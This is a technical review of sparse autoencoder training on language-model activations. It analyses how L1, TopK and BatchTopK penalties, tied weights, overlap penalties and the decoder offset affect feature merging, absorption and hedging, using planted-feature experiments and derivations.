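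Whether the diagonals or the planted features have the lower average L1 penalty also depends on the distribution of magnitudes. On a single input, the diagonals have the lower penalty when the smaller magnitude is more than about 41% of the larger, which is true of 59% of the pairs in the second dataset. If the magnitudes instead followed the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, the cloud of points would be round and the average penalties would be equal. If they were exponentially distributed, with many weak activations and few strong ones, the planted features would have the lower average penalty, 2.00 against 2.12 for a mean magnitude of 1. So the experiment doesn't show that L1 merges independent features in general.

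*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general claim and gives a proof that L1 and TopK both strictly favour merged latents when the reconstruction is equally good. The proof assumes that one merged latent can exactly replace the separate ones, which requires a fixed ratio between their magnitudes. If the magnitudes are independent, the TopK half of the claim fails because the merged and unmerged dictionaries both need two latents.

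In the third dataset, both penalties favour the planted features. Representing a single feature of magnitude a with its own latent gives an L1 penalty of a, while reconstructing it from two diagonal latents raises the penalty to √2·a. The average L1 penalty is lower for the planted features than for the diagonals once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. In this dataset 75% do, so L1 can explain why more autoencoders learned the planted features, but not why others still learned combinations.

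Those failures probably come from the training process. In a comment on the first dataset, Till noted that few of the autoencoders had reached the exact diagonals, although these would have given the lowest loss. He suspected that such a small autoencoder easily gets stuck in a *local minimum*, a solution that no small change can improve even though a better one exists. Anders replied that, in preliminary results, larger dictionaries with more features seemed to get stuck less often.

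The explanation needs qualifying for the third dataset, because the exact diagonals are not a local minimum of the L1 penalty there. Rotating all four latents together in either direction lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. However, the slope at the diagonals is zero, so training could still stay near them for a while. If it did not, the failed autoencoders must have been stuck in a less regular arrangement, perhaps with two latents sharing a direction.

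The small size of the experiment also makes merging unusually easy. Two sets of two features contain four features and form four pairs, so a dictionary of pairs needs no more latents than a dictionary of features. Two sets of five contain ten features and form 25 pairs, and each pair is much rarer than the features in it. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features as the sets grew. A commenter pointed to an earlier experiment with many more features, in which autoencoders recovered the true features under some settings. Anders noted that most of that experiment's measures were averages over all features, which could hide a few strongly correlated pairs.

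### Penalising overlap between latents

Till also proposed penalising decoder directions that aren't at right angles to each other. Latents for "the in mathematics" and "the in physics", for example, would be penalised because they overlap, since both contain "the". The simplest version of the penalty adds up the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of latents. In an early trial described in the comments, a related penalty on an autoencoder with 8,192 latents reduced the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, at about the same L0. This suggested that the penalty did little harm to reconstruction, but it wasn't evidence that the latents were closer to the true features.

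Anders and colleagues first tried penalising the average cosine similarity, but on the four planted features the autoencoders learned the same diagonal combinations as before. The diagonals are as far apart from one another as the planted features are, so the penalty is the same for both.

With absolute values, as Till had proposed, some of the latents also collapsed onto the same direction. Identical latents and opposite latents both have an absolute cosine similarity of 1, so a collapsed pair has no higher penalty than x1 and x2 in their correct positions. To separate, one of the identical latents would have to pass through a position at 45 degrees to the others, where its absolute similarities add up to 2.12 instead of 1.

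Anders and colleagues didn't take this as evidence against the remedy in larger models, and there is a good reason not to, since merged latents usually do overlap. In the earlier example with f1 and (f1 + f2)/√2, the cosine similarity is 0.71, and penalizing it would reduce the merging. If γ times the squared similarity is added to the L1 loss, the best direction for the second latent contains about 0.18 parts f1 to one part f2 when γ = λ, instead of equal parts, and about 0.02 when γ = 10λ. A little merging remains at any finite γ, just as a slight tilt remained at any positive λ when f2 sometimes fired alone.

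In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) made this idea practical for large dictionaries. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would be slow, so they randomly divide the latents into eight groups at each training step. Within each group, they find each latent's highest cosine similarity to another latent, square it and average the results to get the penalty. Squaring concentrates the penalty on the closest pairs, and latents in opposite directions incur no penalty. They added this penalty to BatchTopK, which has no L1 term.

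On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with an L0 of 70, the added penalty reduced absorption by 65% and *composition* by 15%, but made reconstruction slightly worse. Composition is the share of the variance in the decoder directions that a second, smaller autoencoder, like the one Leask and colleagues used, can explain with about four active latents per direction. A high value suggests that many latents are mixtures of the same few parts. The comparison was repeated on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, again with an L0 of 70.

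| Autoencoder | Composition, Gemma | Absorption, Gemma | Composition, Llama | Absorption, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.413 | 0.490 |
| BatchTopK | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| BatchTopK with overlap penalty | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

The fall in composition partly follows from the method itself, because perpendicular directions are harder to rebuild from a smaller set of parts, whether or not they match the model's features. The fall in absorption is better evidence, since that test also depends on when latents fire. Jin and colleagues retrained both kinds of autoencoder with five random seeds and a budget of 100. Average absorption fell from 0.191 to 0.082, a reduction of 57%. In a separate comparison, 4.6% of latents never fired with the overlap penalty, compared with 0.06% without it.

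The paper's method, C²R, also penalises similar latents, but in proportion to how strongly they fire across a batch. This stops the penalty from pushing rare latents away from their directions early in training. C²R left 0.9% of latents unused and reduced average absorption to 0.066, although the 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the simpler penalty.

Other researchers have varied what counts as overlap:

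- *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared inner products of all pairs of decoder directions to a TopK autoencoder.
- *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises latents that a second autoencoder can rebuild from a few parts, so it uses the idea behind the composition measure as a training signal.
- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. The reported benefit was fewer unused latents, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found for the penalty on decoder directions alone.

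These penalties would not have helped with the four features that Anders and colleagues planted, because rotating all the latents together doesn't change how much they overlap. They also rely on the true features being nearly perpendicular. Till recognised that a strong penalty could distort features that point in similar directions, and proposed comparing reconstruction errors to check for this. The small losses in reconstruction suggest that near-perpendicular latents can describe the activations well, but they don't establish that the model's own features are perpendicular, since the diagonals also reconstruct the toy data perfectly.

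L1 and BatchTopK's budget can be compared more directly in the results without an overlap penalty. In those results, L1 had higher composition than BatchTopK on Gemma but lower composition on Llama, so neither method consistently merged features more by this measure. L1 had higher absorption on both models, and more than three times as much on Llama.

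## Absorption with and without shrinkage

L1 autoencoders had more absorption than BatchTopK ones on both Gemma and Llama. Shrinkage could explain this, but the L1 penalty also favours absorption when nothing shrinks. Planted parent and child features help to separate the two explanations, because if shrinkage causes absorption, removing shrinkage should also remove absorption.

### Why L1 makes activations too small

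Suppose a feature fires with magnitude m and a latent points exactly along it. If the latent's activation is a, the loss is

(m − a)² + λa

Its derivative with respect to a is −2(m − a) + λ, and setting this to zero gives

a = m − λ/2

If a feature's magnitude m is below λ/2, the best activation is zero. Otherwise it is m − λ/2. (The proximal operator for L1 subtracts λ instead, because its definition halves the squared error.) With λ = 0.2, a feature of magnitude 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and a feature of magnitude 0.3 gets 0.2, which is a third too small. The decoder can't compensate, because its columns have length one.

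The incentive to merge latents comes from the L1 penalty itself, and shrinkage slightly weakens it. For each active latent, however strong the feature is, shrinkage adds λ²/4 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by λ²/2, so it lowers the total loss by λ²/4. Two separate latents get this reduction twice, while a combined latent gets it only once. That is why the saving from merging calculated earlier, 0.234λ − 0.1λ², includes a negative term.

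The amount of shrinkage varies. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a shrinkage factor for L1 autoencoders trained on Gemma-7B, where 1 means the outputs have the right size on average. The factor was 0.835 for an autoencoder trained on the output of a feed-forward layer and 0.982 for one trained on the residual stream at the same depth. Two others had factors above 1, but they used only about 5% of their latents.

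With TopK, BatchTopK or an L0 penalty, an active latent's loss depends on a only through (m − a)², which is lowest at a = m.

A *gated* autoencoder removes shrinkage differently, by splitting each latent's job in two:

z = ReLU(w_mag · x + b_mag) if w_gate · x + b_gate > 0, otherwise 0

In a gated sparse autoencoder, a gate determines whether a latent fires, and a separate calculation determines how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. It can lower the gate's value without shrinking the output, as long as that value stays positive, because the gate only turns the latent on or off. But the penalty is still lower when one gate opens instead of two, so the incentive to merge features remains even though gating removes shrinkage.

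### Four planted features under L1

The basic experiment in *A is for Absorption* uses four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, all with magnitude 1. One fires on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million samples, using an L1 penalty with λ = 0.00003. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four.

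They then allowed one of the rarer features (the child) to fire only when the common one (the parent) did. The child still fired on 5% of inputs, or a fifth of those where the parent fired. The two unrelated features kept their own latents, but the autoencoder absorbed the parent into the child's latent. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (Chanin, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier post on the same set-up, gives sample activations. The parent's latent fired at 0.99 when the parent appeared alone. When both features were present, it did not fire, and the child's latent fired at 1.42, close to √2, the length of the two features' sum.

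Shrinkage can hardly explain this result. Such a small λ should reduce activations by only 0.000015, according to the formula. Even if the training code averaged the squared error over the 50 dimensions instead of summing it, the reduction would be below 0.001. Shrinkage was also the same in both runs, but absorption occurred only in the run where the features formed a hierarchy.

The reduction in loss from absorption was also tiny, about 0.0000009 on average, because the child is present on only 5% of inputs. Nothing else in the loss distinguishes the two dictionaries, but training might drift towards the absorbed one for some other reason. A run with λ = 0 would help settle this, but the paper doesn't describe one.

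### How the encoder silences the parent's latent

Chanin and colleagues also prove that every increase in absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Here f1 is the parent, f2 is the child, and δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none, with separate latents) to 1 (full).

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | f1 − δf2 | f1 |
| Child's | f2 | f2 + δf1 |

When the parent appears alone, its latent gives f1 · (f1 − δf2) = 1 and the child's latent gives 0, so the output is f1. When both features are present, the child's latent gives 1. The parent's latent gives 1 from the parent and −δ from the child, or 1 − δ in total. The output is then

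(1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2

which is correct for every δ. The encoder takes away exactly as much of the parent as the child's decoder column adds back. At δ = 1, the parent's latent stops firing, as in the "animal" and "dog" example.

In the proof, the L1 penalty on an input with both features is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. This overstates the decrease, because the child's decoder column gets longer as δ increases. If every column has length one, the child latent's activation must be √(1 + δ²) instead of 1. With this correction, the penalty still falls over the whole range of δ, as the values below show.

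| δ | Parent's latent | Child's latent | L1 penalty | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Training under L1 can therefore move towards absorption in small steps that each lower the loss. The number of active latents stays at two until the parent's latent is completely off, so an exact L0 penalty would fall only at the last step. This argument holds even if no activation is too small.

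### When absorption is only partial

The proof assumes that both features always have magnitude 1. Chanin and colleagues observed the partial absorption described earlier when they let the parent's magnitude vary around 1. The post reports a standard deviation of 0.1 for this variation, while the paper reports a variance of 0.1.

| Parent's magnitude | Child's magnitude | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
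|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A latent that fires at 1.27 with a unit-length decoder column and supplies 1.00 of the child must also supply about 0.78 of the parent. The parent's latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's magnitude is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the magnitude is 0.75, nothing is missing, so the parent's latent stays off and the output contains slightly too much of the parent.

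When both magnitudes are 1.00, the L1 penalty is 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents, although two latents are active either way. Unlike in full absorption, the parent's latent still fires on most inputs with the child, but so weakly that someone using the autoencoder might dismiss it as noise.

When the child sometimes appeared without its parent, the amount of absorption depended on the penalty's strength. The post gives activations under two penalties for a case where the parent was present 95% of the times the child appeared.

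| λ | Parent's latent, both present | Child's latent, both present | Child's latent, child alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

With the stronger penalty, absorption was complete, but it now harmed the reconstruction. The child's decoder column contained equal parts of both features, so when the child appeared without the parent, the output was still about half child and half parent.

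The post also reports, without explaining why, that the encoder direction of the child's latent contained some of the parent in this run. The decoder column offers a simple explanation. With that column, the best activation is 1.41 when both features are present and 0.71 when the child appears alone. The encoder can produce both values only if it adds about 0.71 for the parent. It then needs an offset of −0.71 or lower to keep the latent inactive when the parent appears alone.

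The large amount of absorption is harder to explain. As calculated earlier, the loss should be lowest when the child's column tilts towards the parent by about λ/2 times the ratio of joint to solitary appearances. If the child appears alone 5% of the time, the predicted tilt is about 0.05 for the weaker penalty and 0.19 for the stronger, but the activations imply tilts of about 0.4 and 1. The training code may have weighted the two parts of the loss differently from the formula, or training may not have reached the lowest loss. Either way, the experiment shows that a stronger L1 penalty increases absorption, but its λ values are a poor guide to how much absorption to expect elsewhere.

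### Absorption without an L1 penalty

Noa Nabeshima's *matryoshka sparse autoencoders* (2024) tests a logarithmic penalty on hierarchical features. This penalty rises more slowly as an activation grows, so it shrinks strong activations less than weak ones. Nabeshima constructed a tree of orthogonal features in 30 dimensions, where a child could appear only when its parent did, and used as many latents as features. The feature magnitudes varied only slightly around 1. In the standard autoencoder, parents' latents again did not activate when a child was present. Absorption therefore does not require L1's constant pressure on strong activations, although a logarithmic penalty still causes some shrinkage.

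Nabeshima then removed most of the absorption without replacing the penalty. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder adds up several losses, each calculated using only the latents up to a different point in the list. A parent feature's latent near the start of the list must often reconstruct the input without the child's latent, so the loss increases if it doesn't fire when the child is present. In most of Nabeshima's runs, each latent fired whenever its feature was present. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) also reports much lower absorption at an L0 of 40, with slightly worse reconstruction.

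However, the first part of the list is itself a very small autoencoder, which makes hedging more likely. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues built data with one parent feature and three child features, and added a separate loss for the parent's latent. When this loss had a high weight, the latent's encoder direction gained positive components of the child features, as in hedging. When the weight was zero, those components were negative, as in absorption. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled and the autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly. In a larger dictionary, a single weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

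A BatchTopK autoencoder provides a cleaner test of shrinkage because it has no penalty on activity. *A is for Absorption* used 12 orthogonal features for this test, since TopK methods are difficult to use with only four. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, and the child fired on 60% of those. The other ten features fired independently, each on 15% of inputs, and all magnitudes were 1. The autoencoder still absorbed the parent into the child's latent, so shrinkage isn't necessary for absorption.

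Whether the hierarchy was enough on its own depends on the budget k, which the paper gives as 2 in the text and 12 in the caption of the results figure. The text is probably right, because a budget of 12 would allow one active latent per feature on every input, which is hardly a restriction. The paper also explains the result by noting that absorption improves reconstruction at a given k, which makes sense only if the budget is tight. The 12 may be the number of features.

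With k = 2, the budget was slightly too small for the planted features. On average, the number of active features per input is

0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14

With separate latents, the autoencoder would therefore have to leave out an average of 0.14 features per input, giving an average squared error of about 0.14. With absorption, it doesn't need a second latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child, so the average number of active latents falls to 1.90. This fits within the budget and allows perfect reconstruction, so the reconstruction error favoured absorption in this run.

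With k = 3, both dictionaries would have zero error, and the loss wouldn't favour either one. If the autoencoder still absorbed the parent, the cause would have to be the hierarchy or the way training proceeds. The paper contains no run with a budget clearly at or above 2.14. If k really was 12, the published result would be such a run, and it would be surprising. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered correlated features in BatchTopK runs with a sufficient budget, but those runs don't test this case because the features also appeared without each other.

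### Language models without shrinkage

The example of "short" in Gemma-2-2b also comes from an autoencoder that doesn't shrink activations, one of the JumpReLU autoencoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. The decoder column of the latent for "short" has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the similarity of the main S latent. But on "short" the latent fires about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's decoder column, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the letter the model named.

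To measure how often this happens, they first trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations, to recognise a token's first letter. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the autoencoder's latents for that letter fired. Such a token counts as absorbed if one other latent contains part of the probe's direction and has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

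Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and several TopK and L1 autoencoders that they trained on Llama 3.2 1B. They trained the TopK and L1 autoencoders only to check whether absorption occurred in both, not to compare their rates. The measured rates are probably too low, because a token doesn't count as absorbed if the latent for its first letter fires even weakly, so the measure misses partial absorption.

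As in the BatchTopK toy model, removing shrinkage doesn't remove absorption in these results. They also don't separate the effect of feature hierarchy from that of a tight sparsity budget, because the true L0 of a language model is unknown. BatchTopK's lower absorption in the Llama-3-8B comparison could come from the missing L1 penalty, the absence of shrinkage or other differences in training.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

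Absorption requires a latent to detect one direction and reconstruct another. In the fully absorbed pair, each latent's two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

Real autoencoders also show a mismatch between encoder and decoder directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured an average similarity of about 0.8 between the two in Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The values were lower still for a similar collection trained on Llama-3.1-8B. This mismatch doesn't prove absorption, because when features aren't exactly at right angles, a separate encoder direction can also filter out faint signals from similar features. Anthropic gave this as a reason for leaving weights untied.

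Tied weights make the absorbed pair impossible. To be inactive when the child is present, the parent's latent must encode f1 − f2. With tied weights it would also decode to f1 − f2, which subtracts the child from the reconstruction whenever the parent appears alone. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tying the weights was enough to recover all four planted features under L1. It also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions had to overlap slightly, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect. The untied autoencoder absorbed the parent in both cases.

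However, the child was present in only 20% of the parent's appearances in these experiments, which gave separate latents a lower average L1 penalty than merged ones. Tied weights still allow a different kind of merging, with one latent along f1 − f2 and another along f1 + f2. This pair also reconstructs both kinds of input exactly. When the parent appears alone, both latents fire at 0.71, and when the child is present too, only the f1 + f2 latent fires, at 1.41. The L1 penalty is 1.41 in both cases. With separate latents, the penalty averages 1 + q, where q is the share of the parent's appearances that include the child.

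Separate latents have a lower penalty than the merged pair at q = 0.2, but a higher one once q exceeds about 0.41. Training might still stop at separate latents, because rotating them towards the merged pair raises the penalty at first. So tied weights rule out one form of merging, but under L1 they don't guarantee that separate latents have the lowest loss.

The method was less successful on a language model. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the toy-model post, reports that tied JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b still showed absorption or something similar. The post gives no absorption rates, so it is unclear whether tying the weights reduced the problem.

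The proposed explanation is that Gemma has more features than the autoencoders had latents. To test this, the post created 20 features at right angles and trained a tied autoencoder with only five latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder perfectly recovered the five that contributed most to the reconstruction error. The post then made feature 12, which had no latent, appear whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. The latents for features 5 and 7 each took on part of feature 12 and a negative component of each other. The negative components probably prevent the output from containing feature 12 twice when both latents fire.

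This is hedging, and tied weights don't prevent it because it affects the encoder and the decoder in the same way. A penalty on overlapping latents wouldn't have helped either, since the five latents were already at right angles.

The mixed latents fired strongly when their main feature was present and weakly when feature 12 appeared alone. Adding a loss term that discouraged these weak activations restored the planted features in the toy model. The term hasn't worked well on language models so far, possibly because strong and weak activations overlap there.

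Tying the weights may also make autoencoders less sparse. One commenter on the first post said the loss is large on real models, but *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* uses tied TopK autoencoders and cites earlier work that found little effect on performance. Tied weights should reduce sparsity somewhat if they prevent absorption, because the parent's latent then has to fire on every input that contains the child.

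## TopK and BatchTopK when too few latents may fire

Tied weights were enough to prevent absorption in the four-feature L1 experiment, but they don't help when too few latents may fire. If an input contains three features and only two latents may fire, the reconstruction is better if those two latents also carry part of the third feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (ICML 2026) used planted features to test how much merging this limit causes.

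### Five features and a budget slightly too small

In their smallest experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five mutually orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f0, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. They used BatchTopK because it sets L0 directly and allows fractional values, since it fixes the number of active latents across a whole batch.

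With a budget of 2, the autoencoder recovered all five features. With a budget of 1.8, the latents for f1 to f4 each gained a positive component of f0 but no components of one another. This run started from the correct dictionary, so the error came from training, not from a bad starting point. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, these latents gained a negative component of f0.

Negative components could matter for *steering*, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to a language model's activations to change its output. If a latent for French poetry also contains some negative "Harry Potter", steering with it pushes the activations in a direction that may not correspond to any concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain the disappointing results of steering with sparse autoencoders, but they didn't test this.

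Merging depended on both the correlation and the budget. At a budget of 1.8, merging was absent at zero correlation and grew as the correlation approached −0.5 or 0.5, the most extreme values possible when the other four features are uncorrelated. With the correlation held at 0.4 or −0.4, merging grew as the budget fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the planted features. The pattern was the same when the features overlapped slightly, although that test needed a budget of 1.9 because 1.8 damaged the latents too much.

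### Larger sets of features, and budgets that are too large

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then planted 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations between them. An earlier post on the same problem, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, used 20 features, 19 of which were twice as likely to fire when f0 did. All of these autoencoders had as many latents as features.

| Features | Reported true L0 | Budget | Result |
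|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 5 | 3 or 4 | f0 mixed into all the other latents |
| 20 | about 5 | 5 | all features recovered |
| 20 | about 5 | 6 | slight errors with no clear pattern |
| 20 | about 5 | 8 | most latents wrong |
| 50 | 11 | 5 | every latent affected |
| 50 | 11 | 11 | all features recovered |
| 50 | 11 | 18 | many latents correct, others mixed |

The published firing probabilities for these two models don't quite match their published true L0. In the 50-feature model, the probabilities fall linearly from 0.345 to 0.05, which gives a true L0 of 9.9, not 11. Those in the 20-feature model give about 6.3, not 5. The features may have fired at somewhat different rates from the ones listed. The five-feature model's settings are consistent, since 5 × 0.4 is 2.

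A budget that is too large causes a different kind of failure. The post's explanation is that there are then several ways to reconstruct the data perfectly, and training has no reason to choose the right one. A small example (not from the post) shows how this can happen. Take two features and any positive number c:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | f1 | f1 − c·f2 |
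| Second | f2 + c·f1 | f2 |

When f1 appears alone, the latents fire at 1 and c, and the output is f1 − c·f2 + c·f2 = f1. The reconstruction is also exact when f2 appears alone or with f1. The only disadvantage is that f1 now needs two latents even when it appears alone. If the budget equals the true L0, the extra latent takes a place that another feature needs, but a larger budget has room for it.

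The post also reports training on the sum of the reconstruction errors at budgets of 4 and 8. With equal weights, f0 had its own latent again, but the other latents still contained some of it. With a weight of 20 on the larger budget, the autoencoder recovered all 20 features. Including the smaller budget apparently prevented a degenerate solution at the larger one. The smaller budget should still favor merging at that weight, but probably too weakly to show up in a plot of the latents.

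### Why the true dictionary looks worse on a reconstruction plot

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and favoring the method that reconstructs better at a given L0. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post to the paper, argues that this way of comparing them is wrong when L0 is too low.

Because the planted features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could build an autoencoder with exactly the right directions and compare it with a trained one at the same budget. On the 50-feature data, with a budget of 5, the correct autoencoder had an average squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one, even though every latent in the trained one was wrong. With a budget of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much of the variance as the correct one, although their latents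 barely resembled the planted features.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the correct dictionary, because its offsets are all zero and the trained autoencoder's aren't. According to the companion post, magnitudes vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so leaving out the weakest six of eleven active features should give an error of about 4.8, close to the reported value. The best possible decoder offset would reduce this to roughly 4.1, still far above 2.73.

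So below the true L0, this kind of plot can rank a wrong dictionary above the right one. A training method that found a language model's true features would look worse than earlier methods. Above the true L0, the plot can fail to distinguish correct dictionaries from degenerate ones, since both can reach zero error.

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b at budgets of 16, 32 and 64, and BatchTopK had the better reconstruction on both models. The improvement could come from giving more latents to complicated inputs, as intended. But if those budgets were too small, it could also come from more effective merging, and reconstruction error can't distinguish the two. Better reconstruction also didn't always preserve more of the language model's performance. On Gemma, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at all three budgets, but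 preserved more of the model's performance only at 16.

### Tilting one latent towards a missed feature

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a proof, their Theorem F.2, of why a small budget makes the correct dictionary unstable. It assumes orthogonal features, tied weights, no offsets and a TopK budget. Start with one latent per feature, and tilt the latent for feature i slightly towards another feature j:

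l_i = (f_i + ε·f_j) / √(1 + ε²)

Only inputs on which latent i fires are affected. If the two features have magnitudes m_i and m_j, there are three cases.

| Feature j | Squared error | Slope at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| present, but its latent is left out | (m_j − ε·m_i)² / (1 + ε²) | −2·m_i·m_j |
| present, and its latent fires | ε²(m_i² + m_j²) / (1 + ε²) | 0 |
| absent | ε²·m_i² / (1 + ε²) | 0 |

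In the first case, the error falls in proportion to ε. In the other two, it rises only in proportion to ε². With both magnitudes at 1, a tilt of 0.1 saves about 0.20 on every input where feature j is left out and adds 0.01 or 0.02 on the others. If feature j is left out less often, the best tilt is smaller, but it is never zero. Averaged over all inputs, the slope of the error is

−2 · P(A) · E[m_i·m_j | A]

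where A is the event that latent i fires while feature j is present and left out. If A ever happens, the slope is negative, and the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

With TopK, A must happen for some pair of features whenever an input has more than k active features, because the latents for the k strongest features fire and the latent for at least one other active feature doesn't.

With BatchTopK, the same condition applies to a whole batch, so features are left out only if the n inputs in the batch contain more than n × k active features. Even with k equal to the true L0, about half of batches will exceed this limit by chance. In the five-feature experiment with batches of 500 (the paper gives the size as 1,024 elsewhere), this should leave out about 1% of the features' appearances. So the theorem's condition technically holds even at a budget of 2, but the resulting tilt was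 apparently too small to notice.

### What the decoder offset changes

The theorem predicts more merging than the experiments show. The slope it derives is negative for every pair of features that sometimes fire together while one of them is left out, so each latent should take on positive components of many other features. In the five-feature experiment, any two of f1 to f4 fire together on 16% of inputs, yet their latents took on no components of one another. Merging with f0 was also absent when the correlation was zero, and negative when the correlation was negative.

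Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say that the slope changes sign for negatively correlated features, but this doesn't follow from their formula. Magnitudes are positive whenever both features are present, so the average of m_i·m_j is positive whatever the correlation.

The likely explanation is the decoder offset b_dec, which the theorem leaves out but the trained autoencoders had. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, recomputes the derivative with the offset included.

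Let b be the component of the offset along f_j, and let x_j be the magnitude of feature j, or zero if it is absent. The encoder subtracts the offset from the input and the decoder adds it back, so when latent j fires, the output contains the correct x_j for any b. Let S be the set of inputs on which latent j does not fire. On these inputs the output contains b instead of x_j, so the best b is the average of x_j over S.

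Now tilt latent i towards f_j as before, and let a_i be its activation. The slope of the error becomes

−2 · P(S) · E[a_i·(x_j − b) | S]

Since x_j − b averages to zero over S, this is the same as

−2 · P(S) · Cov(a_i, x_j | S)

Latent i now gains a component of f_j whose sign matches the covariance between latent i's activity and feature j being missed. The component is positive if latent i tends to be active when feature j is missed, and negative if it tends to be silent then. If the two are uncorrelated, there is no first-order pressure to merge. This holds with or without tied weights, because tilting only the encoder direction has no first-order effect.

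The relevant covariance is the one within S, which can differ from the correlation between the features. With a large batch, BatchTopK behaves almost like a fixed threshold, so whether feature j is missed depends on its own magnitude and not on which other features are present. In that case, the covariance within S has the same sign as the correlation between the features.

The slopes below come from applying both formulas to the five-feature experiment, assuming that every magnitude is 1, that the correlation is between the features' firings, and that a budget of 1.8 leaves out a random tenth of each feature's appearances. A negative slope favours a positive component of f0.

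| Correlation with f0 | Slope without offset | Slope with offset | Merging in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.046 | −0.025 | positive |
| 0 | −0.029 | 0 | none |
| −0.4 | −0.012 | +0.025 | negative |

Only the formula with the offset gives the right sign in all three rows. The one-latent hedging experiments also support it. When Chanin and colleagues made the two features independent, the latent contained only feature 1, and the decoder offset contained feature 2 at a magnitude of 0.2, exactly its firing probability. They consistently found the same pattern for features without their own latent. For their positively and negatively correlated pairs, the formula with the offset gives slopes of −0.0375 and +0.0375, whose signs match the merging they observed. Without the offset, both slopes would be negative.

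The evidence is indirect because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report the offsets that their BatchTopK autoencoders learned. A simple way to test the calculation would be to train with the offset fixed at zero. If the calculation is right, f0 should then mix positively into the other latents at all three correlations.

### Why per-input TopK may behave differently

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK. They expect their BatchTopK results to carry over, since the two methods differ only in whether they select latents per input or per batch. However, the formula with the offset suggests that this difference matters.

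TopK lets at most k latents fire on each input, so a feature can be present without its latent firing. Suppose there are five independent features, each present on 40% of inputs, and k is 2. If feature j is present but left out, two of the other four latents must be firing, so each fires with probability 0.5. If feature j is absent, fewer than two of the other features may be present, so each of their latents fires with probability of only about 0.35. The other latents are therefore more active than usual when feature j is missed, even though the features are independent.

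The covariance within S is then positive, and the slope is about −0.019, about three quarters of the slope that a correlation of 0.4 produces in the BatchTopK example. So TopK should merge independent features when its budget is too small, while BatchTopK shouldn't. With negatively correlated features, the competition would work against the correlation and could cancel it. Nobody seems to have checked these predictions on planted features.

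There may also be no value of k that works for every input in TopK. A higher k leaves out fewer features, but it activates more latents than simple inputs need.

| k | Inputs with more than k features | Inputs with fewer than k features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 34% |
| 3 | 9% | 68% |
| 4 | 1% | 91% |
| 5 | 0% | 99% |

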